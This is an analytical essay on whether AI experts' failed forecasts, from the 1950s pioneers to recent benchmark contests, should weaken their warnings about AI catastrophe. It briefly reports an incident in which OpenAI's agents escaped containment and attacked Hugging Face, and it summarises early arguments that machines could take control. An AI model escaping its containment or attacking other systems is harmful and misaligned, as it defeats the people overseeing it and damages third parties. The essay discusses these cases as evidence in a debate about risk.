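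Cantrill recommends a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, whose researchers consulted 11 specialists in areas such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology. They left out AI experts to avoid predicting how capable AI would become, and asked what AI would need to be able to do to cause extinction. That is a useful question, but someone still has to judge whether AI will be able to do it, and virologists would be outside their expertise in judging that, just as Hinton would be in judging virology.

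Cantrill also notes, as reassurance, that OpenAI's agents got out and attacked Hugging Face because of an ordinary containment failure. Better precautions could therefore have stopped them, but the failure also shows that a leading laboratory can make an ordinary mistake while testing a dangerous system.

Marc Hyden of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the broadest version of the argument in *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, published on September 21. He began with the supposed Mayan prophecy that the world would end in December 2012 and with the climate activist Greta Thunberg, who "seemed to forecast an apocalypse by 2023", then presented AI as the latest such fear. Neither case has much in common with AI. The Mayan date marked the end of a calendar cycle, and the idea that the world would end with it is modern. The message Thunberg shared in 2018 said humanity had to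 stop using fossil fuels within five years to avoid being wiped out. That was an extreme claim, but it set a deadline for action rather than a date for the end of the world.

Hyden makes little use of the comparison between AI doomsday and the Mayan one. He leaves readers to decide whether the AI industry or President Trump, who had called the whole thing a hoax, was telling the truth. He recommends that companies adopt safety restrictions voluntarily and that Congress reject a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligent AI. He is therefore arguing about who should manage the risk. If AI doomsday were like the Mayan one, companies would have no reason to restrict themselves either.

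The science writer Philip Ball is harder to classify. The subtitle of his article *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) cites the field's record, claiming of people who work in AI that "most of their predictions have been wrong", but most of the article is about expertise. Ball asks how Hubinger arrived at a risk above 10% and suspects the number has no basis. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, and Ball objects that anyone could have told that story without inside knowledge. Ball is also unimpressed by Hinton's prize, because Hinton makes claims about AI and consciousness that exasperate cognitive scientists.

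Unlike Huang, Ball applies the same standard to optimists. He scorns the forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. That forecast has years left to run, so neither it nor the 10% figure is a failed prediction. Ball objects to both because he thinks the people making them are speaking outside their knowledge. He says as much in a later article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he writes that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing".

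If Ball is right, the public should give less weight to estimates from inside the industry. The risk could still be large, because an unsupported estimate could be too low as easily as too high. Ball also fears that talk of extinction distracts politicians from fraud, deepfakes and other harms that he thinks need urgent legislation. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether Hinton is right.

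### Did events prove the "doomers" wrong?

The critics discussed so far cite forecasts about other subjects, but David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that the story behind the AI warnings had itself failed. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote in August 2025, in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*. He described those narratives as predicting a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model uses its intelligence to improve itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in different things. Tyler Cowen, the economist who republished the post, agreed that OpenAI's new model GPT-5 counted against the more extreme scenarios.

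Sacks's argument is better than the one about radiologists because he tests a prediction that is part of some people's case for catastrophe. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* read his main point as being that fear of one dominant model now looked far-fetched. But it also noted that technology leaders can lose to competitors that don't yet exist, as the early search engines lost to Google. Sacks granted that the situation could change.

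Sacks has been right so far that the leading models are close in performance. According to the research group Epoch AI, they still scored close together in November 2026, more than a year after his post.

The other part of the story, AI improving AI, has moved in the direction the "doomers" expected. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI's share of AI research had grown, so it is hard to call self-improvement a refuted idea. Several companies could also speed up together. Their models' scores would then stay close while all the models became more dangerous.

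Sacks's argument also applies to fewer people than he suggests. Christiano warns of a loss of control but expected gradual progress, so evidence against a sudden take-off supports his forecast. Hinton's argument about subgoals doesn't depend on a single model becoming dominant. Having several powerful AI systems may reduce the risk of a monopoly, which Sacks says he fears most, without reducing the risk of systems that nobody can control.

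Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, went further than Sacks and wrote that the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, had been "effectively proven wrong". In response, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared Krishnan to someone who heard in 1906 that the risk of a great war was growing and announced in 1911 that the danger had passed (Zvi, 2025, *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*). Zvi allowed that Krishnan would have a reasonable case if "imminent" meant within six months or a year, but said that most people who use the word in this debate mean years.

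The analogy shows that a quiet interval can be weak evidence against a warning. It doesn't show that the AI warning is right, because Zvi chose a case in which the war came, and someone could defend any failed prophecy by saying that it is still 1911. Byju's complaint about gloomy predictions that are forever updated applies to that defense. People who give warnings can answer the complaint by saying in advance what would lead them to lower their estimate of the risk.

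Zvi lowers his trust in forecasters whose predictions fail, but mainly for the kind of prediction they got wrong. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Zvi estimated that the true share that September was about 40%. He concluded that people should put less weight on Anthropic's projections, mainly those about how fast people adopt AI, because he thought Amodei had misjudged adoption more than capability.

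### Interests and the need for credibility

Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that AI laboratories run on, so a slowdown would cost it money. Sacks was an investor and served an administration that wanted rapid AI development, and Byju had spent years training for the job that Hinton said had no future. Huang suggests that some AI companies warn of danger in the hope of favourable regulation, and Ball suggests that alarm can help sell a product by making it sound powerful. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, which makes a commercial motive less likely, though attachment to a cause can also bias a person.

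These interests matter less when a listener can check the claim. Anyone who doubts that hospitals employ more radiologists than in 2016 can look it up, so it doesn't matter whether the person who says so sells chips. But Huang gives no calculation for his estimate of zero risk by 2030, so a listener has only his word for it. His interests are therefore as relevant to that estimate as Hinton's record is to the 10% estimate. Zero is also a more extreme claim than 10%, because it leaves no room for error.

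Hinton depends on being believed in a way that Huang does not. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink called people in his position norm entrepreneurs. Norm entrepreneurs campaign for a new standard of conduct before most governments or companies accept it. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, the Swiss businessman who helped found the Red Cross and campaigned for armies to spare medical staff and the wounded. In their account, such campaigners first try to persuade some states to adopt a new norm. Once enough have, often around a third of all states, others follow without much need for argument, and eventually people take the norm for granted.

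Credibility matters most at the beginning of this process. Once a norm is law, courts and officials enforce it, and people obey it whatever they think of whoever first proposed it. Before then, a campaigner without office has to rely on persuasion, expertise and organisations willing to help. Hinton wants governments and companies to treat the loss of control over AI as a serious risk, but he has no power to make them. He would lose most of his influence if people stopped believing him, whereas Huang will still run Nvidia if he turns out to be wrong about the risk.

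Hinton's supporters can make this weakness worse. According to Ball, Sanders told *Newsnight* that someone would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves were giving such warnings. This argument relies on the experts' authority instead of their reasons, which encourages critics to look for the experts' mistakes.

### Do exposed mistakes reduce trust?

Researchers have studied whether failed predictions lower trust most closely with tornado warnings, because there are many of them and people soon find out whether they were right. For most of the past few decades, roughly three-quarters of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings have been false alarms.

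Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied whether false alarms affect tornado deaths and injuries in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They used a regression, which separates the effects of several factors, to compare American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different shares of false warnings in the past. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of warnings that were false, a typical difference between places, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

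That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter did not measure trust. They inferred that people had responded less to warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways the regression missed. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues measured trust in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), using a large survey of people in a tornado-prone region. Respondents who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter after a hypothetical warning. When the researchers compared the answers with records of real warnings and tornadoes, they found that people's impressions of accuracy partly followed the local record but also depended on their knowledge and demographic characteristics. The reputation of whoever issues the warnings can therefore be better or worse than the record justifies.

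In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of simulated nights. Failing to salt before a freeze brought a large penalty. Participants received advice from a computer, and the experimenters varied how often it gave false alarms. Participants made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both.

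This is mildly encouraging for people who give warnings as probabilities, as Hinton does. But LeClerc and Joslyn's participants were dealing with an ordinary event and saw the outcome after each decision, so they could learn how far to rely on the probabilities, which nobody can do with a 10% risk of extinction. The tornado studies also concern one source that repeats the same kind of warning. That makes them more relevant to the argument that people have heard too many prophecies of doom than to the argument about radiologists, in which the earlier forecast was about something else.

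The closest evidence on individual scientists comes from *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016), by Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek. They surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers about hypothetical scientists whose studies other researchers had repeated to see whether the findings held up. Respondents judged the scientists more by how they pursued knowledge and responded to the new evidence than by whether the original finding was true. They also preferred scientists with dull but certain results to those with exciting but uncertain ones.

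These findings suggest that Hinton's record could both raise and lower trust in him. He has called the radiology forecast a bad prediction and explained what he overlooked, the sort of response that helped the hypothetical scientists. But the 2016 forecast was an exciting claim made with far more certainty than his evidence supported. Real disputes are also more hostile than surveys. Bolt's article presents Hinton's admission as further proof that he was wrong, so the admission may raise his standing among people who hear it from him but lower it among those who hear it from his critics.

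No experiment seems to have tested whether learning of an AI expert's failed prediction changes how much people believe the expert's warnings. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by showing everyone Hinton's warning, telling one randomly chosen group about the radiology forecast, and telling another about both the forecast and his later explanation of the error. They could then ask each group how much it trusts Hinton and how likely it thinks an AI catastrophe is. If trust fell but the estimate of the danger stayed the same, people would be drawing only the weaker conclusion that they should defer to him less.

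## How wrong were the early AI pioneers?

Ball's complaint that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong covers forecasts going back to the 1950s, when the field's founders expected machines to match people within a decade or two. Several of their forecasts were off by thirty years or more. But critics usually quote the same three or four men, and a journalist may have invented one of the most quoted lines.

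### The famous forecasts

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) contains the best known of these forecasts. The paper is the text of a speech that Herbert Simon gave in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957, so its ten-year deadlines fell in late 1967. Simon and Allen Newell had helped write a program that found proofs in mathematical logic. They thought it had begun to show how people use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to solve problems that have no fixed procedure. They admitted that successful programs of this kind were "still very few" (extracts in Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020), but they still made four predictions. The table lists them with three others that critics often quote.

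| Forecast | Made by | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer will be "the world's chess champion" | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Fulfilled in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov |
| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Arguably fulfilled in 1996, with the Robbins problem |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | No agreed date |
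| "Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about such programs | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Not fulfilled |
| Machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | Simon, 1960 | 1980 | Not fulfilled, least of all for manual work |
| "The problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | Marvin Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation", so by about 1997 | Missed, though arguably close to true by 2026 |
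| There will be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" | Minsky, according to *Life*, 1970 | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, but Minsky denied saying it |

The chess forecast is the easiest to score, and it took nearly forty years to come true instead of ten. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, points out that Deep Blue's match was not for the official title, but Kasparov was widely regarded as the best human player. Sullivan's closest match for the theorem forecast was the Robbins problem, an algebra question that had been open for about sixty years when a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved it in 1996, although the program did not come up with the theorem it proved.

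Luke Muehlhauser traced many such quotations to their sources for Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation. Muehlhauser (2016) dates Simon's remark about "any work" to 1960, although lists often give 1965. Simon added that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, meaning those in which machines outperformed them least. He expected these to include some manual work and some face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

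That reading seems too generous. Comparative advantage affects which jobs employers give to machines, so it qualifies Simon's deployment forecast. It doesn't soften his capability forecast, that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* quotes another passage from 1960 in which he expected researchers to duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities "within the next decade". Simon was much too confident about what machines would be able to do, but fairly sensible about which jobs people would keep. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was more accurate on capability than on jobs.

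The *Life* quotation is the most extreme of the seven and the least reliable. Brad Darrach's article quotes Minsky as saying the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke, and that within months of reaching human level its powers would be "incalculable". According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described a robot as ready to explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Critics can instead cite the 1967 forecast, which Minsky published himself.

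### Dreyfus, Lighthill and the loss of funding

Some contemporaries objected at once. Psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized Simon's speech, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein. The most thorough critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher whom the RAND Corporation recruited to evaluate Newell and Simon's research. RAND released his report over their objections, according to Brey (2001).

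*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared the 1957 forecasts with what researchers had achieved two years before the forecasts were due. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Herbert Gelernter, who had built a program that proved geometry theorems, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but they were not. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, also with disappointing results. In each area, Dreyfus found a dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties. He quotes the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who explained that translation researchers had solved many problems quickly because they had started with the simplest ones.

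Dreyfus also accused Newell and Simon of keeping quiet while their chess program lost. Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's, drafted a reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which includes a section on whether Simon really hid the difficulties.

Dreyfus thought the difficulties arose because programs needed every relevant fact in an explicit and unambiguous form, and everyday life doesn't supply facts that way. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past races. But on a given day it might matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program would never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them all it would sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. People manage because they can keep such possibilities at the edge of their attention. Language poses a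 similar problem because the meanings of neighbouring words depend on one another. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be poor, but after reading it he concluded that its criticisms of 1960s AI were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

Dreyfus also made overconfident forecasts of his own. He called activities such as the everyday use of language "totally intractable" for digital computers, said there would always be chess games that people could win and machines could not, and thought AI was already near its limit. Today's chatbots run on digital computers and handle ambiguous language well. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus sometimes wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the time. That excuses some of his statements, but he also wrote that a digital computer lacks tolerance for ambiguity "by definition", which is a claim about the machine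 rather than its program.

Dreyfus came close to a better answer when he quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had suggested in 1961 that tasks such as translation might need a computer in which no single component had a simple, describable job. Neural networks work much like that, but engineers can run them on ordinary digital hardware, which Dreyfus did not foresee. If one failed forecast discredited everything else a person said, readers would also have to reject Dreyfus's report, which is the best early account of why the pioneers failed.

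Funders also lost patience, although failed forecasts were only part of the reason. American funding for machine translation dried up after a critical report by a government-sponsored panel in 1966. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill's 1973 report supported industrial automation and brain research but opposed funding a general science of machine intelligence that would unite the two. According to a source that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. According to Communications of the ACM, the Science Research Council had commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. Also in 1973, the US Congress barred the military's research agency, which had paid for most American AI research, from funding work without a direct military purpose. Congress was worried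 about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War, not about AI's lack of progress.

Many accounts call the following years the first "AI winter". An article in Communications of the ACM disputes this, citing membership in the main professional group for AI, which grew from 1,241 people in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. The cuts probably hurt a few famous laboratories more than the field as a whole. A later column in Communications of the ACM dates the real winter to the collapse of a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Muehlhauser found that this 1980s boom was mostly about useful commercial software, not human-level machines. Senior researchers had warned against it, and at a 1984 panel they introduced the phrase "AI winter" for the disappointment they feared.

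### Was the whole field too optimistic?

Critics who quote Simon and Minsky usually treat them as typical. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to look beyond the famous cases in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the 50% year if a forecaster gave one. He counted a survey as one prediction, using the median respondent's date. If someone predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

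The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions commonly differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) were that human-level AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and they rejected the theory because only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

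They concluded that expertise did not visibly improve predictions of this kind, and that everyone should be much less certain about dates. The clustering supports their conclusions, because if forecasters in every decade expect AI in about twenty years, their forecasts contain very little information about when it will arrive. AI could still be close, since people who always predict it in twenty years will eventually be right.

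The database is weaker evidence that forecasters usually predict AI too early. Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 failed predictions, and noted that these had about the same time horizons as the rest. But no machine with human-level abilities existed in 2012, so every prediction that had come due by then had to have failed. The other 80 had not yet come due. The 15 failures show that the earliest dates were too early, but they are almost no evidence about the forecasters who gave later ones.

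The predictions were also a poor sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 made by individuals came from three groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the database worked with an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded, so they may have found that circle's predictions more easily than others. Most early papers on AI didn't mention a timetable. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, and newspapers had less reason to quote them.

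A 1972 poll by Michie gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show adult human intelligence. In Muehlhauser's figures, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Nearly three-quarters therefore expected it to take more than 20 years, and they were right. The 42% who said more than 50 years were also right, since no computer had reached that level by 2022.

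The poll also shows how a list of failed predictions can mislead. Someone searching Michie's poll for failures in 1993 would have listed about 18 respondents, all of them too early, and left out the other 49. The list would have looked much the same if nearly every respondent had been too early. The web page *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* openly selects its entries this way, describing itself as a curated list of forecasts that proved far too optimistic. Such a list can show that eminent people made bad mistakes, but not how common those mistakes were. In Armstrong and Sotala's database, by contrast, a survey like Michie's would count no more than a single remark by Minsky.

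A fair test has to score all of a forecaster's predictions. Nine volunteers did this for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 1999 book included many predictions for 2009. They assessed 172 statements and counted a prediction as correct if it had come true by 2011. Of their verdicts, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. Someone choosing selectively from these results could make a long list of Kurzweil's failures or an almost equally long list of his successes. Forecasters are also not the best people to score themselves. In two reviews of his own predictions, Kurzweil credited himself with 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

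Some leading scientists were openly sceptical in the early years. Shannon, who had helped organise the 1956 workshop that founded the field, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, Minsky said he would bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

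Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. He thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours. He admits he cannot know this, and hindsight makes it easy to pick the right side. But Shannon's example shows that a well-informed person could doubt the timetables at the time.

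AI scientists did not continue to overpromise in every decade. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of participants at a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. The organisers asked for the earliest date by which machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

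### Did the early warnings depend on the timetables?

Several scientists warned about intelligent machines in the same years, and their warnings relied much less on dates. Turing predicted in 1950 that by 2000 machines would pass for human about 30% of the time in a short conversation. In a 1951 lecture, he warned that once machines could think they would soon surpass people, and that at some stage we should expect them to "take control", though he gave no date for that.

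Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who studied control and communication in machines and animals, gave a different warning in 1960. He argued that if people use a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Wiener had misjudged the machines of his day. Dreyfus quotes him as saying in 1959 that chess programs could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle of a game, when the best programs were losing to beginners. But his argument about purposes would hold for any sufficiently fast and capable machine, whenever someone builds one. Hinton's argument about subgoals is closely related.

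I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking, is a harder case because he combined a warning with a timetable. In 1965 he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that such a machine could design even better machines, so it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that the machine let people keep it under control. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. According to Muehlhauser, Good had guessed 1978 in a 1962 paper, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

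Good's dates were wrong, and he postponed them, as critics complain that doomsayers do. His error counts against the urgency of his warning, because a government that believed him in 1965 would have rushed to prepare for a machine that nobody had built even by 2025. His reasoning about what would happen once the machine existed is unaffected, because nobody could have tested it by 2000.

Michie's poll shows that researchers could consider AI dangerous without expecting it soon. Müller and Bostrom report that he also asked about the risk of intelligent machines ultimately taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Only 27% of the full group expected human-level machines within 20 years. Unless very few people answered the question about risk, some of those who called it substantial must have thought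 human-level machines were more than 20 years away.

### What do the pioneers' errors imply about scientists today?

Many of today's prominent AI scientists built their careers on neural networks, an approach that the pioneers rejected. Simon, Newell, Minsky and their colleague John McCarthy all favoured symbolic AI, in which people write explicit rules for a computer to follow. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book that proved limits on what simple neural networks could do, and funding for such networks soon "dwindled to almost nothing", according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser cites. Hinton still spent much of his career working on neural networks. The pioneers' forecasts failed partly because they trusted the wrong method, and Hinton was one of the people who thought it was wrong, so it makes little sense to count their failed forecasts against him.

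Armstrong and Sotala cite research finding that experts make their best judgements on repeated tasks with quick feedback. Researchers forecasting the first machine with human-level abilities have neither repetition nor quick feedback, whether they work on symbolic AI or neural networks. The pioneers also took success on easy problems as a sign that harder ones would soon be solved. Hinton made a similar mistake in 2016, when he concluded from AI's skill at recognising images that radiology would end as a profession.

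Today's forecasters start with more advanced AI. In 1957 Simon had a program that had proved 38 known theorems from a logic textbook, while AI in 2026 has solved famous open problems. Less remains to be done, but what remains could be the hardest part, as Bar-Hillel argued about translation.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish two kinds of progress: grind, which comes from more work and money and which people can predict fairly well, and insight, which requires a new idea and which people can hardly predict at all. Simon and Newell thought they already had the main ideas and only needed to extend them. A scientist who now expects human-level AI within a few years because computers keep getting faster is making the same assumption, and ought to explain why no important idea is missing.

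But researchers may find a missing idea sooner than anyone expects, so forecasts that depend on one can be too late as well as too early.

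## Do recent forecasts of AI progress run too fast or too slow?

Since 2015, people who put dates or numbers on AI progress have underestimated its future capabilities more often than they have overestimated them. The pattern is clearest for work that requires no physical action, such as mathematics. Forecasts of AI deployment have been too fast in some cases and too slow in others.

Quoting only the overoptimistic enthusiasts would suggest that forecasts run too fast, so the same test should apply to enthusiasts and sceptics. A forecast is wrong if the event came well before or well after the date the forecaster gave, counting "never" as a date. Forecasts that gave no date, or that nobody can judge yet, are left out.

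### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by June 30 of each of the next four years. The tests included MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level.

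When the forecasts were made, the best system scored 6.9% on the MATH benchmark. The contestants' median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. They had not expected AI to reach that level until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was wildly optimistic.

The size of this miss was partly due to luck. Google released the record-breaking model, Minerva, on the day the first round closed. If it had waited a day, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the contestants' forecast of 21% for June 2023, when the best score was 69.6%, would still have been far too low.

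The table gives the results of this first round and of a survey on progress during 2025, which the website AI Digest ran.

| What people forecast | Due | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
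| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | End of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | End of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
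| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | End of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% |

Small prizes and software limits may partly explain the 2021 contestants' errors. The prizes averaged about $80 per person for each test, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty contestants could express. Steinhardt therefore also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score higher in 2026 than it already did in June 2022.

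The contestants overestimated progress on only one test, which measured resistance to deliberate attack. AI's capabilities were improving faster than they expected and its robustness more slowly, which is worse for safety than the reverse.

Some forecasters learned from the miss. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the next round of forecasts, including his own. The Hypermind contestants were again far too low on MMLU, where OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 86.4%. But the results on both tests fell comfortably within the range expected by Steinhardt and by the users of Metaculus, another forecasting site. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated progress on such tests, and that superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range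 forecasts) underestimated it even more.

Test scores may be a special case, because developers can easily target them. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 questions whose outcomes are now known and found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are informative about AI. One tracked the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

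The 2025 survey is the most relevant to the argument from failed predictions, because its respondents were unusually worried about AI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of the 421 respondents saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. If people who worry about AI tend to exaggerate, these respondents' forecasts should have been too high. Of their five median forecasts of test scores, two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The respondents were volunteers, mostly early in their careers, so the result doesn't show that every worried scientist forecasts well.

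The forecasters also underestimated deployment, and this was their largest error. The companies' revenue reached almost twice what the forecasters expected. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. They did overestimate how much the public would come to worry about technology.

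### How have researchers' dates for human-level AI moved?

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers the same questions several times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, and compares it with one from 2022. The table shows when the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance of each outcome.

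| Survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

No single one of these dates is reliable, because the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. The two questions describe nearly the same event, since a job is made up of tasks, yet the answers differ by about 70 years or more. The question format also mattered in 2023, when respondents who had to name a year for a given probability put the first outcome 17 years away, and those who had to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

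The change between surveys is more informative, because the wording stayed the same. The date for the first outcome barely moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in a single year, when people first used ChatGPT and GPT-4. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that prediction markets and forecasting models based on computing power had also moved towards earlier dates. They think this agreement strengthens the signal, but it probably does so only a little, because everyone involved was reacting to the same new AI models. Researchers came to believe that they had expected human-level AI too late, but this doesn't mean their earlier forecast failed, since it could still turn out to be right.

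Some of the surveys' narrower forecasts can already be checked. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022. They also expected AI to drive trucks better than people by 2027, but that deadline hasn't passed yet.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In 2023, researchers thought it would take 27 years for AI to be able to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but it took three. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents started on the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, on August 28, 2026, and solved it within 88 hours.

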